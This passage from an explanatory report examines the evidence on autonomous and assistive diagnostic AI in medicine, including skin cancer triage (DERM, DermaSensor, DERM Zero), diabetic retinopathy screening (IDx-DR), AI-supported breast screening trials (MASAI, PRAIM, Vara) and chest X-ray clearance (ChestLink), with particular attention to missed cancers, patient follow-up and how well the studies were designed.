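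Some of the 30 people will come back when their moles grow or bleed. If ten of them did, and somebody connected each new diagnosis with the earlier discharge, the measured sensitivity would be 98%. But they may return months or years later, through a different hospital or a routine referral. Thomas and colleagues counted a returning patient as a missed cancer only if the patient came back within six months. Before their study began, four lesions had come back to the Birmingham service and turned out to be cancer, and only one of them had done so within six months. (DERM had not cleared any of the four.)

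NHS England expects DERM to discharge about 30% of cases, and family doctors made more than 650,000 urgent skin cancer referrals in 2023/24. If the whole country used DERM and 99.5% of the people it cleared were free of cancer, it would discharge nearly 1,000 people with skin cancer a year. Dermatologists would miss some of those cancers too, and hospitals don't routinely trace the people dermatologists discharge either.

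The remedy is to link records so that a later cancer diagnosis can be traced to the original discharge. An independent University of Southampton study, *REAL-DERM*, will try this. The plan is to use the existing NHS records of at least 200,000 adults from up to 16 trusts, half of them in pathways with DERM and half without. Researchers will compare autonomous DERM, a DERM pathway that can send cases on to teledermatology, teledermatology alone and direct referral to a specialist. Skin Analytics is not leading the study and will have no say in interpreting the findings.

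With 100,000 patients in the DERM pathways, there could be 150 or more missed cancers to trace, enough for a useful comparison with the people dermatologists discharged. The study will be less able to settle the question about skin colour. About 6,000 of those patients would have skin cancer, and if the national share holds, fewer than 30 of those 6,000 would be from Black and Asian ethnic groups. Even if DERM missed none of 30 such cancers, its true miss rate in these groups could be as high as 10%.

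The study has other limits. The trusts are not randomly assigned to use DERM, so their patients and waiting times may differ for reasons unrelated to the software. Slow-growing cancers may not appear in the records before NICE's 2028 review, and a record of skin cancer doesn't always show whether the cancer was in the mole DERM assessed. In mid-2026 the researchers were still completing approvals, while more hospitals were adopting the software. Skin Analytics tells hospitals that it is responsible for generating the evidence and that they don't have to take part.

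A hospital could keep some of the information at much lower cost by having a dermatologist read a random tenth of the cases DERM clears. For 10,000 eligible patients, this would take about 400 reads and cost £6,800. It would find only one or two missed cancers, so a single hospital would learn little. Ten such hospitals together would find about 18, enough to notice if DERM began to miss twice as many. The sample would do almost nothing for the nine-tenths of patients with missed cancers who fell outside it, but the NHS could use it to estimate how many of them there were.

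## Tests used by family doctors and by patients at home

A hospital that has stopped giving a second read to cases DERM has cleared can start again because it employs dermatologists, but a family practice or pharmacy usually has nobody who could do the second read. Companies now sell diagnostic AI for such places, and the best argument for it is that many of the patients would otherwise wait weeks for a specialist or never see one.

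### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, often without early symptoms. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. US guidelines recommend a yearly eye examination. However, *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites a study in which only 50% to 60% of people with diabetes on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, had one. The share was 30% to 40% in smaller health systems and poorer urban populations.

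IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, lets family practices do their own testing for diabetic retinopathy. A staff member photographs each retina twice, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, which includes any swelling at the centre of the retina. Patients who do should see an eye doctor, and the others should be tested again in 12 months. In 2018 IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine to receive FDA authorization.

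The evidence came from a trial by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. It included 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, at 10 American primary care practices. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye before took the pictures for IDx-DR after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of the retina's thickness. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing IDx-DR's results.

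IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild retinopathy according to the centre's reading of the photographs, a sensitivity of 87%. Its specificity was 91% after the researchers adjusted for having deliberately recruited some high-risk patients. It detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so nearly all of those it missed had a moderate form that next year's test might still find in time. Abràmoff founded the company that made IDx-DR, and the company paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the trial ended.

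Few family doctors can read a retina, so most can't add much by looking at the pictures, but they can learn. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Spanish programme in which general practitioners already read retinal photographs, and an AI tool improved their sensitivity in a study of more than 42,000 patients. The same tool working alone cut clinicians' workload more than fourfold without missing any sight-threatening cases. Eye doctors might also add less than expected. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies in which ophthalmologists who looked directly into the eye had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% by the same grading scale.

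But an eye doctor would notice other diseases. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result. It did the same for 13 of 26 people with changes that can point to macular degeneration. IDx-DR isn't meant to find these conditions, but a patient who hears that her eye test was negative may well think her eyes are healthy.

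### When the photograph fails

IDx-DR checks the quality of the pictures before it looks for disease. In the trial, staff could try three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try three more times. About 24% of patients needed the drops. Of 852 people, 33 (4%) got no result, and ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. A failed test is therefore a good reason to refer the patient, and a practice that just records it as "done" could leave a sick patient worse off than before.

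Pictures fail much more often when staff don't use eye drops. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. They avoided drops because these can be dangerous for some people when no eye doctor is present, and they didn't let staff retake pictures the software had rejected. Only 63% of patients got a result. Staff couldn't take a full set of pictures for 10.5%, and the software rejected the pictures of another 26%.

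The patients without a result were older, averaging more than 60 years compared with 46 for those with a result, and they tended to have smaller pupils and worse sight. Staff failed to get a full set of pictures for 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. So the test was most likely to fail in some of the people who needed it most. These were hospital patients, and failures are probably less common in a family practice.

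Picture quality also depends on practice. A medical student in the study produced unusable pictures for 47% of patients on the first day, none on the fourth, and 19% after a break of 196 days. A small clinic that tests a few people a month may never get as good as one that tests people every day.

### From a positive result to an eye doctor

The strongest evidence that IDx-DR gets more people tested is a randomised trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. All 81 young people who were offered the test at their diabetes clinic took it, while 18 of the 82 in the comparison group went to an eye doctor within six months. One adult patient told KFF Health News that getting tested now takes minutes, whereas he used to take a bus to a specialist, have his pupils dilated and wait a week for the result.

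Adoption has been slow. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*), but *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US* (Shah, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) found low use in national records. Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports that fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had eye imaging of any kind. The share tested by AI must therefore have been lower.

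A positive result helps only if the patient then sees an eye doctor. In the youth trial, 16 of the 25 patients who tested positive (64%) saw one within six months. The trial compares this with 22% of the comparison group, but those patients had no test result to worry them. A fairer comparison comes from a randomised trial in Rwanda, one of six studies reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025). In that trial, 51.5% of patients attended a follow-up appointment within a month when an AI helped to grade their pictures, compared with 39.6% when people graded them alone. Rahmati and colleagues attribute the difference to the speed of the AI's results.

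The review's main finding, that AI nearly doubles the odds of follow-up, is hard to interpret because it combines studies of whether people took the test with studies of whether they acted on the result. The overall odds ratio of 1.89 is also lower than the review's separate figures for adults (2.75) and young people (11.06), which suggests that it depends heavily on how the review combined the studies.

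A rough calculation shows how much depends on follow-up. Suppose 190 of 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy, which is close to the rate among IDx-DR trial participants who weren't recruited for being at high risk.

| | People with retinopathy who reach an eye doctor and get a diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No AI, half of patients see an eye doctor who misses nothing | 95 |
| No AI, half see an eye doctor who finds 73% of cases | 69 |
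| Everyone takes the AI test, 64% of those flagged see an eye doctor | 106 |
| Everyone takes the AI test, 35.5% of those flagged see an eye doctor | 59 |

The 64% comes from the youth trial, and the 35.5% from a Stanford programme, where Rahmati and colleagues report follow-up within three months. In the last row, the clinic tests twice as many people but helps fewer of them than it would with no AI. Human review of the images wouldn't solve this problem. In *Eye and Systemic Disease Management Changes After Teleophthalmology Screening in Primary Care*, an eye clinician read the images remotely and recommended that 80 patients see an eye doctor, but records showed that only 35 reported doing so.

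The maker's promise about liability doesn't cover this either. Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021), in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, write that because IDx-DR is fully autonomous, its maker, Digital Diagnostics, "assumes liability for the performance of the AI", which they think makes doctors more willing to use it. *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use* says the American Medical Association recommends that developers of autonomous AI accept such liability, but *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement exceptional.

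The promise is a good answer to the complaint by Toro-Tobon and colleagues that developers leave doctors responsible for the software's safety. But as worded, it applies only to the AI's performance. If IDx-DR correctly flags a patient and nobody arranges her appointment, she may go blind even though the AI performed well. Even for the AI's own mistakes, a clinic would need to read its contract, since Saenz, Harned and colleagues note in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023) that developers may negotiate limits on what they owe.

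### A light probe for family doctors

DermaSensor is a handheld device that leaves the decision with the doctor, who places its fibre-optic tip on a mole or other lesion. The tip shines white light into the skin and collects the light that scatters back. Cancerous tissue tends to scatter light differently, so an algorithm compares the pattern with those of known cancers. The screen then shows "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". An "Investigate Further" result includes a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the lesion resembles a cancer.

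The FDA authorized the device in January 2024 to help doctors who aren't dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient aged 40 or over. The doctor must already find the lesion suspicious, and must not rely on the device alone. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced by the medical-software firm Innolitics, describes a pivotal study of 1,579 suspicious lesions from 1,005 patients in the United States and Australia. Doctors scanned every lesion without seeing the result, and every lesion was then biopsied.

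DermaSensor flagged 214 of 224 cancers and severely atypical moles, a sensitivity of 95.5%, compared with 83.0% for the study's primary care doctors on the same lesions. But it also flagged about four in five harmless lesions. Its specificity was 20.7%, compared with 54.2% for the doctors. It was less sensitive to melanoma, the most dangerous of these cancers, flagging 24 of 29 cases (83%), although with so few cases the true figure could be from 64% to 94%.

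A doctor therefore learns little from "Investigate Further" alone. About one in six lesions with this result was a cancer or severely atypical mole, compared with one in seven of all lesions in the study. The score is more useful. Of the lesions that scored 10, 61% were malignant, compared with 3.3% of those that scored 2. A score of 2 was thus no more worrying than a "Monitor" result, which had a 3.4% chance of being wrong.

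A negative result, "Monitor", is also less repeatable than a positive one. When doctors scanned 64 lesions repeatedly, a second scan confirmed a negative result only 46% of the time, compared with 95% for a positive one. A doctor who repeats a negative scan to be sure will often get a positive result, with no obvious way to choose between the two.

### What the family doctor can add

A dermatologist who doubts DERM's result can examine the photograph it analysed. DermaSensor instead records a pattern of scattered light, which doctors can't read. A doctor using it can't check how the device reached its result, but she can compare that result with the lesion itself and with what the patient says about it.

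In one of the studies submitted to the FDA, 108 primary care doctors judged images of 50 lesions with and without the device's result. The table applies their results to 1,000 suspicious lesions, of which 142 are malignant, the same proportion as in the pivotal study. The last row uses the device's accuracy in the pivotal study, which tested a different set of lesions.

| | Malignant lesions referred (of 142) | Harmless lesions referred (of 858) |
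|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 116 | 479 |
| Doctor with DermaSensor | 130 | 580 |
| Every lesion DermaSensor flags | 136 | 680 |

With the device, doctors refer about seven more harmless lesions for each additional cancer they refer. That seems acceptable, because a referral usually means an appointment and perhaps a small biopsy, while a late diagnosis of melanoma can be fatal. By using their own judgement, doctors also spare about 100 people a referral that the device alone would have caused, but they miss some cancers that it would have caught.

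In another of the FDA studies, 77 doctors, looking mainly at pigmented lesions, decided whether to refer the patient before and after seeing the device's result. On cancers, they switched from no referral to referral 248 times and from referral to no referral 49 times. The device helped far more often than it misled, but there was about one harmful switch for every five helpful ones.

A simple rule would prevent the second kind of error. The doctor refers every patient she already wants to refer, whatever the device shows, and uses it only to reconsider lesions she would otherwise have left alone. The drawback is that DermaSensor could then never reduce referrals. The FDA's label already has a similar instruction for people with darker skin, for whom there are few data on melanoma. Under it, doctors should base the referral of suspicious pigmented lesions mainly on their own concern. The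 study included only 12 melanomas in patients with Fitzpatrick skin types IV to VI, of which the device caught ten and the doctors eight.

More referrals also mean longer waits to see a dermatologist. Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert (2024), in *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*, put the average wait in the United States at 35 days. They hope the device will help in places with few dermatologists, but only 5% of the doctors in the pivotal study worked in rural areas. They add that MelaFind, an earlier device for dermatologists, went off the market partly because its specificity of 10% led to unnecessary biopsies.

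DermaSensor's specificity was about as low when patients chose the lesions. Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device*, scanned one lesion on each of 150 people who had come to a dermatology clinic worried about it. The device flagged all 22 cancers, but also 116 of the 128 other lesions. In a company document, DermaSensor (2026) says the device ruled out 61% to 77% of benign lesions that had worried patients. Jaklitsch and colleagues got a figure in that range (67%) only by counting scores up to 6 as negative, which would have missed three of the 22 cancers, including one of three melanomas.

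The FDA treats the user's expertise as part of what makes such a device safe. In March 2026, it created a separate category for skin cancer devices used by physicians trained in diagnosing the disease (FDA, 2026). DermaSensor belongs to the category for physicians without that training. Doctors in both categories are still supposed to weigh the device's result against their own judgement, which is harder for those without the training.

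### Two photographs and a discharge

No doctor reviews the cases that DERM Zero clears. The patient, or someone at a clinic or pharmacy, takes one photograph to show where the mole is and another close up. According to Skin Analytics' *Introducing DERM Zero*, the software then either discharges the patient "with no further action needed" or sends the case to the healthcare provider's specialists. DERM Zero has the same class III certificate as DERM, and Skin Analytics has been working with European partners since June 2026 to make it available (Skin Analytics, 2026). Patients reach it through a healthcare provider, who has to deal with the flagged cases, so it isn't quite a consumer app.

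The company supports DERM Zero mainly with DERM's record in the NHS. That record is relevant because DERM Zero builds on the same AI, but the conditions were different. In the NHS, a family doctor had already referred the patient, and staff photographed moles through a dermoscope. DERM Zero uses ordinary photographs, which patients may take themselves at home. Neither the launch announcement nor the product page gives a sensitivity or specificity for such photographs.

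Independent doctors still need to see how accurate DERM Zero is when its intended users operate it, whatever evidence the certification body examined. NICE notes that the British Association of Dermatologists asks for studies in the same clinical setting and population as the intended use. DERM's record in hospitals doesn't meet that standard for use on a phone at home.

Image quality is one reason to expect a difference. HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026) reports that DERM Zero works with 33 phone models. This limits the variation between cameras, but it can't guarantee good light or a steady hand. In the NHS, staff also set aside the moles that DERM can't assess. If DERM Zero has similar limits, patients may have to recognise those moles alone.

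The users will also be healthier on average than people with urgent referrals. Suppose that 100,000 people use DERM Zero and 600 of them have skin cancer, the low prevalence considered earlier for worried people who photograph their own moles. With a sensitivity of 95%, it would flag 570 of the cancers and miss 30. With a specificity between 42% and 70%, the range used earlier for DERM, it would also flag roughly 30,000 to 58,000 people without cancer. Moles that people photograph at home may be more obviously harmless, which would reduce the false alarms. If they aren't, the tool could greatly increase dermatologists' work, which it is meant to reduce.

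Whether the benefit to the 570 outweighs the harm to the 30 depends on what these people would have done without the app. It mainly helps those among the 570 who would have put off seeing a doctor, and mainly harms those among the 30 who would have seen a doctor who recognised the cancer. If most users can't easily get an appointment, DERM Zero could do a lot of good even if it is somewhat less accurate than the hospital version. The case for it is much weaker if most would have seen a doctor anyway.

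### Earlier skin apps and the mole nobody photographed

The results of earlier apps are a reason for caution about high accuracy figures. Clinical Services Journal's *Consumer apps failing to correctly detect skin cancers* reports that researchers in London tested a certified app sold directly to the public with the claim that it could diagnose 95% of skin cancers. They gave it 116 images of two rare, aggressive cancers and of harmless growths. The app rated 18% of the Merkel cell carcinomas and 23% of the amelanotic melanomas (melanomas without the usual dark colour) as low risk, and 62% of the harmless growths as high risk.

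This test was deliberately hard, and an app that did badly on it could still catch 95% of ordinary skin cancers. But the rare cancers in the test grow fast, so a few months' false reassurance can be very harmful, and a patient cannot know that hers is one of them. Other apps have done better on common cancers. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* reports a sensitivity above 90% for SkinVision, a phone app certified in Europe, but calls low specificity a major obstacle to wider use.

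The London researchers could show the app the right lesion, but patients at home may not know which one that is. Marie-Aleth Richard, a dermatologist in Marseille, points out in the same report that such devices "detect only what they are shown". A woman may photograph a large brown spot that has worried her for years and overlook a small new melanoma on her shoulder blade. Even if the app is right about the spot, she may wrongly conclude that she doesn't have skin cancer.

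People who check their skin with the app probably miss lesions often enough to matter. In DermaSensor's pivotal study, about a third of the suspicious lesions were on the upper or lower back, where people can't easily see or photograph them. A dermatologist who examines the whole skin could find these, but most people never have that examination, so the app shouldn't be compared with it. According to Dermatology Times (2025), only 24% of people at high risk get a full-body skin examination, and 11% get one every year.

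DermaSensor has the same limitation, since it tests only the lesions the doctor chooses, but a doctor can ask the patient to take off her shirt. A remote reviewer of DERM Zero's photographs could not. A second read of the photographs it cleared might catch some of the 30 missed cancers in the example, but it would not catch cancers that were not photographed. Asking everyone to have a partner check their back might do more good than the second read.

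### Who finds out about a missed cancer

A clinic that uses IDx-DR will eventually see many of the software's mistakes if patients return. If the software misses a patient's moderate retinopathy, that patient is due for another test in 12 months. After a DermaSensor scan, the family doctor can look at the lesion again at the patient's next visit, though both may forget it.

DERM Zero's discharge has no such second chance built in. If the mole grows, the patient may go to a different doctor who doesn't know about the photograph. The provider that offered the app would learn of the mistake only if that doctor asked about the photograph and reported the error, or if somebody linked the records. As with DERM in hospitals, the company could count the cancers DERM Zero found much more easily than those it missed.

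Providers could reduce the problem by asking everyone they discharge to photograph the mole again after three months. A second picture would give the software another chance to detect a growing cancer and show a reviewer what had changed. It would also reveal some of the mistakes made in the first round. Someone at the clinic or pharmacy would still have to phone the people who didn't reply.

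## Breast screening, from two human readers to none

Most European breast screening programmes have two specialists read every mammogram, even though about 97% are normal. Researchers have tested using AI for one of the two readings. Since September 2026, a German company has had permission to sell software that replaces both readings for mammograms it classifies as clearly normal.

### How double reading works

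In Germany's screening programme, each woman has four X-rays taken, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either sees something suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If they still find it suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more tests, such as ultrasound or further X-rays. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through this process. For every 1,000 women, there were 118 consensus conferences, 42 recalls, 10 biopsies and 6 cancers.

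British services call the last step arbitration, and they run it in different ways. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes five services. Some sent only disagreements to a panel, while others sent every case that a reader wanted to recall. In four of the five, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, so a second human reading is not always independent.

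Two readers still miss cancers. An interval cancer is one found between a normal screening result and the next screening round. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives an estimate that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. The others were invisible at the time or grew quickly afterwards.

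The most obvious way to save work is to let an AI replace the second reader. Kelly and colleagues simulated this with Google's software on the mammograms of 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016. Radiologists would have done 46% fewer ordinary readings but 60% more arbitration readings, because the AI often disagreed with the first reader. The saving in reading time would therefore have been only 32%. The first reader and the AI together missed 40 cancers that two human readers had found, and flagged 231 that the two humans had missed.

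### From two radiologists to one in Sweden

The MASAI trial went further by using AI to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. The software, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to the two groups.

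*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
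| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The results were very good for a change meant to save labour. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only 83 more recalls.

The interval cancers are the better test of safety, because they include cancers that everyone missed at screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which ecancer reports as a 12% reduction. But the difference is 11 women, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the 18% upper limit is just within that margin.

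Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This improvement comes almost entirely from the additional cancers found at screening, since the number of interval cancers hardly changed. Two large groups formed at random should have about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Many of the 65 extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening round. Some might never have caused any trouble, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The extra cancers included 23 that had not spread beyond the milk ducts or lobules where they began, the kind for which this worry is greatest, but also 53 invasive ones. (These numbers refer to cancers found at screening.)

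Gommers told ecancer that the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. That radiologist may have caught many cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI scored 87.1% of the cancers radiologists had found in Norway's screening programme as 10, and the rest lower. If the Swedish cancers had similar scores, radiologists reading alone found around 44 of the 338, which a programme that copied MASAI but dropped the lone reader would have missed.

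MASAI showed that one radiologist with AI, joined by a second for the mammograms the AI scored highest, did at least about as well as two radiologists without it. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and they worked with one AI and one type of X-ray machine. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of reading fewer mammograms twice.

### A "normal" label and a safety net in Germany

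Eisemann and colleagues studied Vara's software in the PRAIM project, which involved 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read each mammogram. The AI labelled 57% of mammograms "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and applied a "safety net" to the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these without help, and the AI raised an alert only if she found nothing wrong. She could then change her mind or dismiss the alert.

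The safety net is a clinician-first arrangement, while the "normal" label shows the radiologist the AI's opinion before she has formed her own. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other reader might have spotted some. The radiologists dismissed the remaining 1,156. As in Strasbourg, some of those alerts may have been correct, and only the women's later records can show how many.

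After statistical adjustment, screening with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use Vara's viewer, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read the mammograms labelled normal in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software had better tools for examining suspicious areas. The researchers had not expected this and had to abandon their original analysis. Before statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, against 6.0 and 38.4 in the comparison group, so the finding that AI didn't increase recalls depends on the statistical model. Several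 checks supported the model, including one with a placebo in place of the AI, but MASAI is stronger evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancer because it used random assignment.

MedTech Dive notes that Vara funded PRAIM. Stefan Bunk, one of the lead authors, is the company's co-founder and chief technology officer.

### How radiologists read the mammograms labelled normal

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram labelled normal, 30 seconds on one with no label and 99 seconds on one in the safety net. The averages were 39 seconds for those labelled normal and 67 seconds for all others. That 28-second difference doesn't measure the time the label saved, because mammograms that are clearly normal are quicker to read anyway. The researchers could measure times only in Vara's viewer, so nobody knows how long the same mammograms would have taken without the label.

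It is also hard to tell whether the label made radiologists careless. The AI calculated its label for every woman, including those whose radiologists didn't use the viewer, which allows a rough comparison. Where at least one radiologist used the viewer, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms labelled normal, or one in about 7,700. Where neither did, they found 25 among 107,164, or one in about 4,300. The lower rate with the viewer is what we would expect if the label led some radiologists to overlook cancers, as the AI's failure to flag cancers seems to have done in Nottingham.

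However, radiologists sent 5.2% of the mammograms labelled normal to a consensus conference when they used the viewer and 5.1% when they didn't, so they weren't simply approving whatever the AI had cleared. The difference in cancers is also small and might be due to chance, and the two sets of mammograms weren't assigned at random.

Radiologists found only these 45 cancers in the mammograms the AI considered normal, which were more than half of the total. That was 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers found in the study. Finding them took about 524,000 readings at an average of 39 seconds each, or roughly 126 hours of reading per cancer. Radiologists also recalled 3,067 women from this group, or 68 per cancer, compared with fewer than six per cancer among the other mammograms. About 3,000 healthy women therefore had extra tests and presumably some anxious days. Sparing women this is the best argument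 for leaving those mammograms unread, and it would hold even if radiologists were plentiful.

### Leaving the normal mammograms unread

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal. The detection rate in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than with two unaided readers, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

The comparison makes the change look better than it is. Leaving mammograms unread can't find cancers, so the gain comes from the AI's help with the suspicious ones, and a programme could have that gain while radiologists still read every mammogram. Compared with AI-supported reading of every mammogram, leaving unread those the AI labels normal misses cancers. In PRAIM, the loss was 45 cancers among 461,818 women, or about one for every 10,000 women screened. The loss would be about 61 if radiologists who never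 saw the label would have found cancers throughout at the rate they did in the comparison group.

Simulations from other countries give some idea of how the trade-off has changed. One of the earliest, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019), used 2,652 mammograms, a quarter of them with cancer. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a recent one that used 30,724 examinations from Norway's programme.

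| | Reduction in reading | Cancers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 simulation, cautious threshold | 17% | 1% |
| 2019 simulation, higher threshold | 47% | 7% |
| PRAIM, normal mammograms unread | 57% | 1.6% |
| Norwegian simulation | about 70% | 2.7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the Norwegian examinations were tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, and the 2019 set had far more cancers than any screening programme. Even so, the results favour the AI clearly enough.

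The closest study to a prospective trial of leaving mammograms unread comes from Córdoba, Spain. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports that a team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot applied two strategies to 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, examinations that the AI system Transpara classed as low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women (about 31 more cancers), but also raised recalls from 4.8% to 5.5% (about 220 more). Both rates rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis.

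Every woman in the Spanish trial also had a standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara. The examinations left unread under the new strategy therefore put the women at little risk. The design is sensible because each woman serves as her own comparison. But the trial can't show how the strategy would work by itself, because radiologists might read differently if they knew that nobody would look at the other two-thirds. Detection rates also leave out the cancers that both strategies missed.

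So the trials with human readers support the last step only indirectly. They show that AI can sort mammograms well and that radiologists do better with its help, but not how many more women would develop interval cancers if radiologists stopped reading some of the mammograms. A randomised trial could measure this, but not precisely. If one more cancer is missed per 10,000 women and every such cancer appears before the next screening round, a trial would need about 2.5 million women in each group to detect the difference reliably, nearly 50 times as many as MASAI. A trial of MASAI's size could still rule out a much larger increase in missed cancers, which would be worth knowing before a whole country changed its programme.

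### Vara's certificate of September 2026

Vara approached full automation in two steps. In October 2025 it announced a certificate that let its software act as an independent second reader, so one radiologist could work with the AI instead of with a colleague. Vara (2025) called the software the only product on the market with this permission for both screening and diagnostic use. The certificate for what the company calls autonomous triage followed on 2 September 2026. At least one radiologist must still read every mammogram that the AI doesn't classify as clearly normal. The product belongs to class IIb, one risk class below DERM.

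The certificate covers organised screening, in which a programme invites women without symptoms, but not the examination of a woman who has found a lump. That limit makes sense because a lump makes cancer much more likely, so a "normal" result is less reassuring.

Vara (2026) cites PRAIM as an important part of the evidence for the certificate. In *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, The Next Web objects that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, which is a different use of the software. The objection is fair, but PRAIM's calculation about unread mammograms is still quite informative because it uses real labels that the AI gave before anyone knew which women had cancer. The calculation doesn't account for any change in how radiologists behave once the normal mammograms are removed. That change might even help, because about one in 70 of the remaining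 mammograms would show a cancer, compared with one in 160 before, and radiologists tend to miss fewer cancers when cancer is less rare.

No screening programme had adopted autonomous triage when Vara announced the certificate. Its chief executive, Jonas Muff, wrote that the company neither expected nor intended an immediate switch. National guidelines set how many people must read a mammogram, whatever a product's certificate allows. The NHS programme, for example, requires two human readers. But Vara says radiologists already use its software in more than half of Germany's organised screening, at over 250,000 examinations a month, so a change in the German guidelines could affect many women quickly.

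ScienceBlog reports that several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, mainly because they are short of staff, and that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

### Four years of ChestLink

Chest X-rays offer a hint of how long adoption might take. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a class IIb certificate for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays that show no abnormalities and leaves all others to a radiologist. Oxipit expected fully autonomous use to begin in early 2023, according to its *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*.

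A hospital that buys ChestLink is supposed to introduce it in stages. Oxipit first runs the software on the hospital's old X-rays to see which kinds it can safely report. Radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff then check its reports on new patients. ChestLink reports by itself only after these checks, with a daily summary of the cases it has cleared. This resembles the NHS's approach to DERM.

ChestLink clears normal X-rays conservatively. In a Danish test described by AuntMinnie, Louis Plesner and colleagues gave it 1,529 chest X-rays, and it cleared 120 (28%) of the 429 that radiologists considered normal. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, so it also cleared about ten of the 1,100 abnormal ones. Roughly one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared therefore had some abnormality, though Plesner said none of the mistakes was major. His team wanted larger studies next, with radiologists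 still reviewing the cleared X-rays.

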